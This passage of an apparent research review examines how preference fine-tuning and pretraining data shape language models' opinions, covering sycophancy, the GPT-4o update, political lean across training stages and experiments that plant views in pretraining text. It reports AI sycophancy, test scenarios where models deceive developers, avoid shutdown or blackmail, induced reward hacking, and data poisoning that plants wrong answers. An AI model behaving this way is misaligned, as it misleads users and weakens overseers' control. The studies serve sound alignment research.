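These are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning, even though three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on this data might penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

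One of their experiments does show cause and effect. LMArena visitors often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these preferences and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its accuracy on other tests hardly changed. A fairly small number of comparisons can therefore determine whether a reward model favours a particular behaviour.

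Raters can favour a feature only if the two answers they compare differ in it. If a model is sarcastic once in a thousand answers and developers draw pairs at random, about one pair in 500 will contain exactly one sarcastic answer. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would have about 200 such pairs.

Developers can change this by choosing the answers differently. The PRISM researchers sampled answers from 21 models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance. Asking for variety can show raters a position that the model would almost never offer unprompted.

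### Agreeing with the user

A reward for agreement favours whichever opinion the user holds, including the belief that the Earth is flat. A stance that the model rarely takes when asked a neutral question can therefore become much more common in conversations with people who hold it.

Shapira and colleagues work out when preference data will produce such a reward. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and compare answers that agree with answers that correct the mistake. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. Their measure of bias is

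B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in half of the pairs and 45% of the time in the rest. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 and −0.20, which average to a B of about 0.10. At β = 0.1, that reward gap would multiply the odds of agreement by about 2.8 if rewards varied little among the agreeing answers and among the corrections.

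Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so B must exceed a margin that depends on the reward model's error on these pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, a B above 0.11 is enough.

In experiments with public reward models, answers that corrected the user earned a higher average reward on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user earned more on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" about an earlier answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, so these figures don't measure how often a chatbot would agree.

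*One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates the effect of a user's opinion on reward models' scores. It takes only questions where a reward model scores the right answer highest when the user expresses no view, then adds a suggestion from the user. All five reward models tested became significantly biased towards the suggestion, though four recent ones did much better than an older one.

The bias can also come from AI raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the judgements of Gemma, a Google model that was following the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model still learned to reward it. In the rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering and agreeable answer about half the time, while commercial AI models acting as judges chose it about 75% to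 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI could therefore increase the bias.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to ratings from a chatbot's users, who rate answers to their own messages.

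### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

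OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

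Changing the weights of the reward signals could make flattery more common even if the signals themselves stay the same. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 points and user ratings raise it by 0.5. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the score falls by 0.22 points overall, and at β = 0.1 the answer's odds fall to about a ninth of their original value. If the two signals have equal weight, the score rises by 0.1 points and the odds rise 2.7-fold.

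Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. Users' approval was a poor test for sycophancy if it had helped to cause the problem.

This is the best-documented case of a reward signal changing the character of a widely used chatbot, but it's unclear how much of the change came from user ratings. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish results from training with and without the new signal. It also gave no figures for how often the model flattered users before the update. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o, so the behaviour may not have been rare.

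### Pretraining enters twice

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

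On 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". The pattern reversed on 27 negative versions, which asked about the worst thing. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning.

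The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, so any remaining difference must come from the starting models. On 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 comparisons from another collection largely removed it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that group's method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

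The experiment doesn't show what in pretraining caused the difference, since Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as data. It relies on one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer ones. Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's values is inferred.

If the inference is right, pretraining influences the exact solution through both the reference model's probabilities and the reward. When the reference and reward models come from the same family, these influences push in the same direction. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses to which its base model assigns high probability would have much the same effect as typicality bias, even if the raters had no such bias.

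When the reward model and the model being tuned come from different families, the reward model can favour answers that the other model rarely gives. Suppose a Llama model answers "Freedom" ten times as often as "Love", and a Gemma reward model scores "Love" 0.3 points higher. Fine-tuning at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" by about 20, making "Love" about twice as common. The rare answer would have spread because of another company's pretraining data, without any rater preferring it.

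### When a rare feature gains

These forces can be combined into one condition. Let L be the logarithm of how many times more likely the common answer is than the rare one in the reference model. Let Δ be the rare answer's reward advantage from everything except typicality, including its quality, its style, its agreement with the user and the reward model's errors. In the exact solution, the rare answer

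- gains on the common one if Δ is greater than αL
- overtakes it if Δ is greater than (α + β)L.

For the two coffee jokes, L is 4.6. If α is 0.57 for the whole joke, the rare joke needs an advantage of 2.6 points to become any more likely relative to the common one, so 93% of raters would have to prefer it on its merits. If 0.57 applies to a per-token average over 20 tokens, 53% is enough, and at β = 0.1 the rare joke becomes more likely than the common one at 64%. The second reading is more plausible, and under it typicality bias is a much smaller obstacle.

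It also suggests that typicality bias penalises some kinds of rarity more than others. Suppose an SFT model starts a numbered list a hundred times less often than it starts a paragraph, but the text that follows is equally predictable in both. Over a 200-token answer, the unlikely start lowers the list's score by only about 0.013 points. If 65.5% of raters prefer the list, as in the Skywork comparisons, that preference gives it an advantage of 0.64 points, about fifty times as large.

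An answer with unusual wording throughout is at a greater disadvantage. If its tokens are on average half as likely as those of a conventional answer, it loses about 0.4 points, and 60% of raters would have to prefer it on its merits to make up the difference. Raters are therefore more likely to promote an uncommon layout or opening than an original prose style. No experiment has tested this prediction directly.

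An uncommon opinion can resemble the list, because changing a few words may reverse an answer's position and leave the rest conventional. Typicality bias would then lower the answer's reward only slightly, and the reward would depend mainly on whether raters like the position, whether the user already holds it, and what the reward model inherited. Raters like those in PRISM would mark the answer down if it presented the opinion as the only reasonable view, but might favour it if it presented the opinion as one of several.

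## Which opinions and values become stronger, and at which stage?

Researchers can test whether preference fine-tuning changes a model's opinions by asking the model the same questions after each stage of training. The earliest studies mostly compared base models with finished chatbots, which seemed to have acquired opinions after pretraining.

### The first comparisons

Perez and colleagues (2022) showed that chatbots echo the views a user has stated. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour through the stages of training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of Americans polled by the Pew Research Center. Models trained with human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003,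 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre, though the Nolan Test classified most of them as moderates. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, about where random answers would score.

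Most chatbots still lean left, including seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* (2026), where Grok was the exception. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of a popular test, but also notes that answers to such questionnaires depend more on the prompt than on the model.

Rozado's tests don't clearly show that fine-tuning gave the chatbots their politics, because the base models often didn't answer the questions. 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Rozado used another language model to match each response to one of the test's permitted answers. Its choices agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time for chatbots but only 56% for base models.

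Errors like these can make a model's opinion look weaker than it is. Suppose a base model favours the left-leaning of two answers 70% of the time when it answers properly, but 60% of its recorded answers are noise, split evenly between the two. The test will record the left-leaning answer 58% of the time. If fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer properly and changes nothing else, the figure rises to 70%, and the model appears to have moved left. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive for this reason, and accepts that the lean could come from pretraining and become visible only after fine-tuning.

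In some formats, a base model's answers contain no usable opinion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice survey questions to three base models. The models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and the paper left these answers out of its analysis.

### Agreeing with the user, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues repeated the Perez test on three models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The table shows how often the model sided with the user.

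| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues found that three base models already agreed with the user more than 70% of the time, counting only responses that reached a clear conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then made all three agree much more often. They also tested whether the models abandon a correct answer under pressure and whether they flatter people who ask for advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference fine-tuning increased sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference fine-tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

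The conclusion seems right for these models, but the scores are so close to 100% that later changes look small. Preference fine-tuning raised Tülu 3's rate of agreement with the user from 84.8% to 92.0%, which nearly halved the share of answers that went against the user. The mixed results also fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that agreeing answers earn more reward than corrections on only a minority of prompts.

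For Olmo 3, the biggest increase came after preference fine-tuning, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The prompts at that stage are mainly mathematics and code, so raters' opinions are unlikely to explain the change. Preference fine-tuning for all three models used DPO or a variant of it, so the result may not apply to models trained on users' thumbs-up ratings, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

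### The politics of the training data

If base models already lean one way, their training text may lean that way too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples of English documents from six open datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting documents without political content as neutral.

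| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
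| Olmo 3 DPO data | Preference fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one across the six datasets, but the ratio was about two to one in pretraining and more than five to one in post-training. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

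Ceron and colleagues also measured the stances of the datasets and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They presented each statement in six wordings with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, enough that even a weak leaning in a base model can show up. The Olmo 3 base model took a statistically significant stance on six of the eight issues, and it leaned the same way as the later versions. This is better evidence than Rozado's about where the lean begins, although the study traced only one model through all its stages.

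Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average. But the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. A high correlation also can't show whether training amplified anything, because the correlation would be perfect even if every stance were twice as strong in the model as in its data.

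### Was the amplified view rare?

Among the political documents in Dolma 3, 64% lean left and 36% lean right, so neither leaning is rare. Left-leaning documents make up only 3.84% of the whole dataset because most documents are not about politics. In the SFT data, the left-leaning share of political documents is 86%. If fine-tuning made Olmo 3 lean further left, it strengthened a view that was already in the majority among political documents in the pretraining data.

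Some positions may also be harder to strengthen. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained separate models to answer survey questions as particular parties, candidates or respondents would. Every training method did worse on centrist and right-leaning groups. The cause could be biases in the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, or something about the positions themselves.

In Olmo 3's DPO data, 82% of the political text leans left, but the effect on the model depends on how the two answers in each pair differ. If both answers support a larger welfare state, the pair adds to the left-leaning share but hardly pushes the model in either direction.

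### SFT sets a starting position

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions through both SFT and preference fine-tuning. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3. They asked the models 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of a sample of 100. The percentages below are averages of these probabilities.

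Stances moved early in SFT, and the direction depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made the smaller Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but the shifts matched the stances in their examples. Of the relevant WildChat conversations, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

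Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets: HH-RLHF, which uses human judgements, and UltraFeedback, which uses ratings from an AI model. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model and stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. They describe the resulting change in values as "minimal to no" drift, but their figures for UltraFeedback, in percentage points, do not quite support this.

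| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support +5, neutral −5 | Support +7, neutral −13 | Support +11, neutral −10 |
| Immigration | Support +11, neutral −10 | Support +2, neutral −12 | Support +18, neutral −17 |
| Climate action | Support +20, neutral −18 | Support +1, neutral −10 | Support +27, neutral −24 |

SimPO increased support for climate action by 27 points, and PPO produced a 20-point increase. Both are larger than the 15-point change that SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration. Many of the other changes are small, so SFT had the larger effect overall, but training on ordinary preference data also changed opinions.

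Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. One possible reason is that many of them were refusals. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and the rest gave a balanced answer. Raters often dislike refusals, as Movva and colleagues found on LMArena. If training makes refusals rarer, whatever opinion the model gives when it does answer will become more common, even if no rater preferred that opinion. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

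### When the two answers disagree

Bhatia and colleagues argue convincingly that many of the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in both preference datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting and one opposing the relevant position. Without using raters, they marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other.

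DPO shifted the models' opinions substantially. The table shows how many percentage points the favoured stance gained in two models already trained with SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3B, support favoured | Llama 3B, opposition favoured | Qwen 4B, support favoured | Qwen 4B, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +90 | +85 | +62 |
| Immigration | +53 | +46 | +56 | +16 |
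| Climate action | +44 | +57 | +37 | +8 |
| Death penalty | +30 | +81 | +16 | +50 |
| Average of all 11 topics | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |

The Llama model's opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, so it must have started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more. Its odds rose at least 300-fold. This is some of the strongest evidence that preference fine-tuning can turn an uncommon opinion into the usual one. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, the value used here, a 64% preference would be enough for a 300-fold increase. The preference in this dataset was unanimous. The opinion was uncommon but not extremely rare, and the Llama model did not have to produce it during DPO, because another model had already written the answers opposing abortion.

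According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and moves the model only partway towards others. The Qwen results fit this, since support grew about twice as much as opposition, but the Llama results do not, because opposition grew slightly more than support on average.

PPO on the same data barely changed the Llama model. The largest gain for a favoured stance was 14 points, on the death penalty. The researchers attribute the small shifts to the KL penalty, and found that lowering its weight, β, allowed larger ones. But even at their usual β of 0.05, a one-point reward gap would multiply an answer's odds by nearly 500 million if training reached the exact optimum. The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the small shifts, unless the reward model scored the two sides almost equally.

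Differences in the training setup are another possible explanation. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. PPO's reward model was also trained mainly on pairs with one supporting and one opposing answer, so it may not have reliably scored the neutral answers that the SFT model often gave. The experiment shows that DPO can shift opinions substantially, but not that it does so more readily than PPO under the same conditions.

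The published changes in stance are identical for the two models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set is probably a mistake. In both sets, PPO raises opposition to climate action by 42 points. If the figures are right for either model, PPO does not always preserve the stances learned in SFT.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

The training data in the value-drift experiments always favoured one side. Real training data contain a mixture of views, and Liu and colleagues varied that mixture directly. They took Pew survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They wrote 25 variants of half the questions for training and kept the other half for testing.

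The researchers varied the share of training examples with one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In methods with several stages, the earlier ones normally used a balanced mixture. For DPO, the mixture determined which group's answer counted as preferred. For GRPO, an automatic check rewarded answers that matched the selected group's, so none of the rewards came from raters.

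A model amplifies the majority if its answers match the larger group more often than the training data do. If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model gives that answer 82% of the time, the amplification is 12 percentage points. The table gives averages over the five training methods and all the uneven mixtures, with the range across the three models.

| Groups compared | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
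|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| College graduates and people with less education | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
| Evangelical Protestants and others | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

The highest possible average is 25 points, which a model would reach if it always gave the majority's answer. On covered questions, the models got about halfway to that maximum, so a minority opinion in the training data became even rarer in their answers. On other questions, the models also moved towards the larger group, but usually by less than its share of the data. With very lopsided mixtures, this effect levelled off.

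Part of the amplification may come from how Liu and colleagues scored the models. They counted only the option with the highest probability, so a model that gives one answer 60% and the other 40% counts as always choosing the first. When they used the full probabilities, the models still amplified the majority.

DPO's training objective predicts this result. If a model starts evenly split between two answers and 60% of preferences favour one, the exact solution at β = 0.1 gives that answer 98% of the time. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy was to give the majority answer every time. Yet the methods that ended with GRPO amplified the majority least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gets no training signal once all eight sampled answers agree. Amplification was also weaker when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

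The researchers then tried to undo an existing preference, using Llama models that ranged from never siding with Democrats to almost always doing so. A second round of SFT with a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them close to neutral. Balanced DPO data left them near where they had started, as the exact solution implies. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to neutral only when the other side's answers made up a clear majority of the data. When the training included GRPO, some models could not be made neutral with any mixture.

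The first stage also affected how easily a prompt could change a model's final opinions. Of the models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched to the Republican answer 39% of the time when the prompt ordered them to, compared with 14% for those that had already favoured Democrats after the first stage.

Liu and colleagues also found that opinions can spread from one model to another through text that expresses no opinions. They had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the larger models' leanings. This adds some support to Rozado's suggestion that chatbots from different companies lean the same way partly because developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, though Rozado doubted that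 this could explain every model's leaning.

### Moral distinctions before fine-tuning

These experiments measure models' answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines models' internal activity instead, which avoids some of the difficulty of questioning a base model. It compares seven base models with their fine-tuned versions, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

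For each moral foundation, such as care, they averaged a model's internal activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave a direction that represented the foundation. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about the foundation pointed further in that direction than posts about other things. The labelled posts did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, though in some cases the separation was only slightly better than chance.

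Fine-tuning changed the strength of these distinctions differently across models. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reweights moral distinctions already formed in pretraining. The directions do affect behaviour, since pushing a model's activations along one of them usually shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected.

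The comparison covers fine-tuning as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning. A clearer distinction inside the model also does not necessarily make a value more common in its answers. For example, a model can detect appeals to authority more reliably and still reject them just as often.

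## Does a view planted in the pretraining data come through?

Ceron and colleagues measured the politics of Olmo 3's pretraining text but couldn't change it to see the effect. Other researchers have added a known amount of text expressing a view or attitude to a model's training data, then compared the result with a model trained without that text, much as Zhao and colleagues did with formats for maths solutions. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether a planted view comes through.

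### Survival and amplification

A planted view survives fine-tuning if the finished model expresses it more often than a model pretrained without the planted text and then fine-tuned in the same way. Fine-tuning amplifies the view if the planted model expresses it more often after fine-tuning than before.

Suppose a model pretrained on data with planted text recommends keeping the moss in 20% of its answers about lawns, and a model pretrained without that text does so in 2%. If fine-tuning lowers these rates to 10% and 1%, it has suppressed the view, but the view has survived because the planted text still makes it ten times as common. If both rates rise to 60%, fine-tuning has amplified the view, but the planted text no longer makes a difference. Most of the studies below test whether the planted view survives.

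Planted text is also more uniform than naturally occurring text that expresses a rare view. People who hold an uncommon opinion word it differently and argue with one another about it, while planted documents tend to make the same point repeatedly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, measured this in about 3,000 documents promoting compassion for animals. On a scale where two texts with the same meaning score 1, pairs of these documents scored 0.48 on average, while pairs of example conversations on the same theme scored 0.21. Repetition probably makes a view easier to learn, so planted text that makes up 0.1% of the data may have more effect than the same share of naturally occurring text.

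### Text about how AI behaves

Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training a model on documents that only discussed its tendency to cheat could increase or decrease its cheating. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at much larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model also received 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total, of text about AI systems that behave well when tempted to do otherwise. Another received the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly. Further models received only about 500 million tokens of such text, late in training.

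Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The planted text covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on those questions, before and after the same SFT and DPO.

| Planted text | When the model saw it | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO |
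|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training only | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI | Very end only | 1% | 15% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI | Mid-training only | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI | Very end only | 74% | 46% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503 questions. After SFT and DPO, the difference on the first set between models trained with and without this text had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 22. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained with the text made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained without it.

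The effect of the planted text persisted in five of the six models. But the planted behaviour became less common in all six, so none shows amplification. In the first model, for example, the share of well-behaved choices fell from 91% to 87%.

The exception was the model that saw text about badly behaved AI throughout training. It ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model with no planted text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, as researchers have found with toxic text. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance could also have contributed to the result.

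The results also differ from what preference fine-tuning alone should produce. Before SFT and DPO, the odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times as high for the model trained without the text about well-behaved AI as for the model trained with it. On any one question, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so the ratio should stay at eight, but it fell to about 3.5. Averages over thousands of questions need not follow this rule exactly, but the rule doesn't apply to SFT, which may have caused much of the drop.

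The behaviour in this experiment wasn't rare either, since the model without planted text already chose the well-behaved action 55% of the time. The planted text also closely matched the test, with about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 questions. Stories about admirable AI characters in other settings had much less effect.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained it on about 340 million tokens of this text, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, models trained on text about good or bad AI behaviour still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On more realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared.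 In the conversations, models trained on either kind of text did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The documents may have made the models more aware of the subject without pushing them towards good or bad behaviour.

Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training a model on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

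### Compassion for animals

Whether a planted value lasts may depend on the subject of later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 documents encouraging compassion for animals. They then trained it further on either general helpfulness or code, using SFT or GRPO. The helpfulness data differed between the two methods. Another model graded the answers to 30 English questions, many about situations that affect animals.

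| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on code | 65.2% |
| GRPO on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| GRPO on code | 30.3% |

SFT on helpfulness lowered the score by 1.12 standard deviations of the question-by-question differences, while SFT on code raised it slightly, which could easily be chance. GRPO lowered the score by 1.89 standard deviations when training on helpfulness and by 0.90 when training on code. The paper concludes that training on code preserves the value much better than training on helpfulness. That is true of both methods in relative terms, but only SFT on code preserved the value, since GRPO on code halved the score.

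The GRPO results are more relevant here because the rewards came from models trained on human preferences, even for code. They suggest that preference fine-tuning can strongly suppress a planted value. The two GRPO runs used different reward models, so the subject of the training may not explain the gap between them. In their earlier paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found the opposite pattern, in which SFT greatly reduced compassion and GRPO left it intact. They appear to have used the same reward model as the later helpfulness run, so the effect of preference training on this value remains unsettled.

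The effect of SFT carried over to other languages, although all the later training was in English. On 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese, the model scored 38.6% before further training, 22.9% after SFT on helpfulness and 48.6% after SFT on code. The gap between the two kinds of SFT was 26 points, compared with 32 in English.

A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave a less reliable result. The code-trained model led by 25.5 points on the test's 67 English questions, but had no lead when the test also included Hindi and Malay. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's weaker answers in Hindi. But in that run the model led by only 2.8 points on the English questions alone, so the original gap may not be real.

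The ten-point rise in other languages after SFT on code may be amplification, but the score also depends on how well a model answers questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary SFT raised the score of a Llama model that wasn't trained on the planted documents from 10% to 17–20%. The helpfulness-trained model may simply have become worse at answering in general, since it also did badly on control questions about things that can't suffer. The later study included no model trained without the planted documents, so it can't show exactly how much of the value survived.

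In another comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught one model compassion with documents and another with example conversations. The document-trained model scored 76.8% and the conversation-trained model 40.4%, but after both were trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The document-trained model had seen far more text about animals, so the format may not explain its early lead.

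Planting a value earlier may help it survive further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on the desired values from the first token of pretraining. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened those values, but these models still did better than models trained on the values later. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier training recovered most of the loss.

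### Preferences that later training ignores

Fine-tuning data rarely compare HP printers with Epson printers, so fine-tuning may do little to remove a planted preference between them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from text favouring the planted answers. After SFT and DPO, the models still favoured these answers more often than models trained without the planted text, even on newly worded questions.

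This is good evidence that the preference survived fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much of it survived, because the researchers measured it systematically only after fine-tuning. They also recorded only which of two answers was more probable, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

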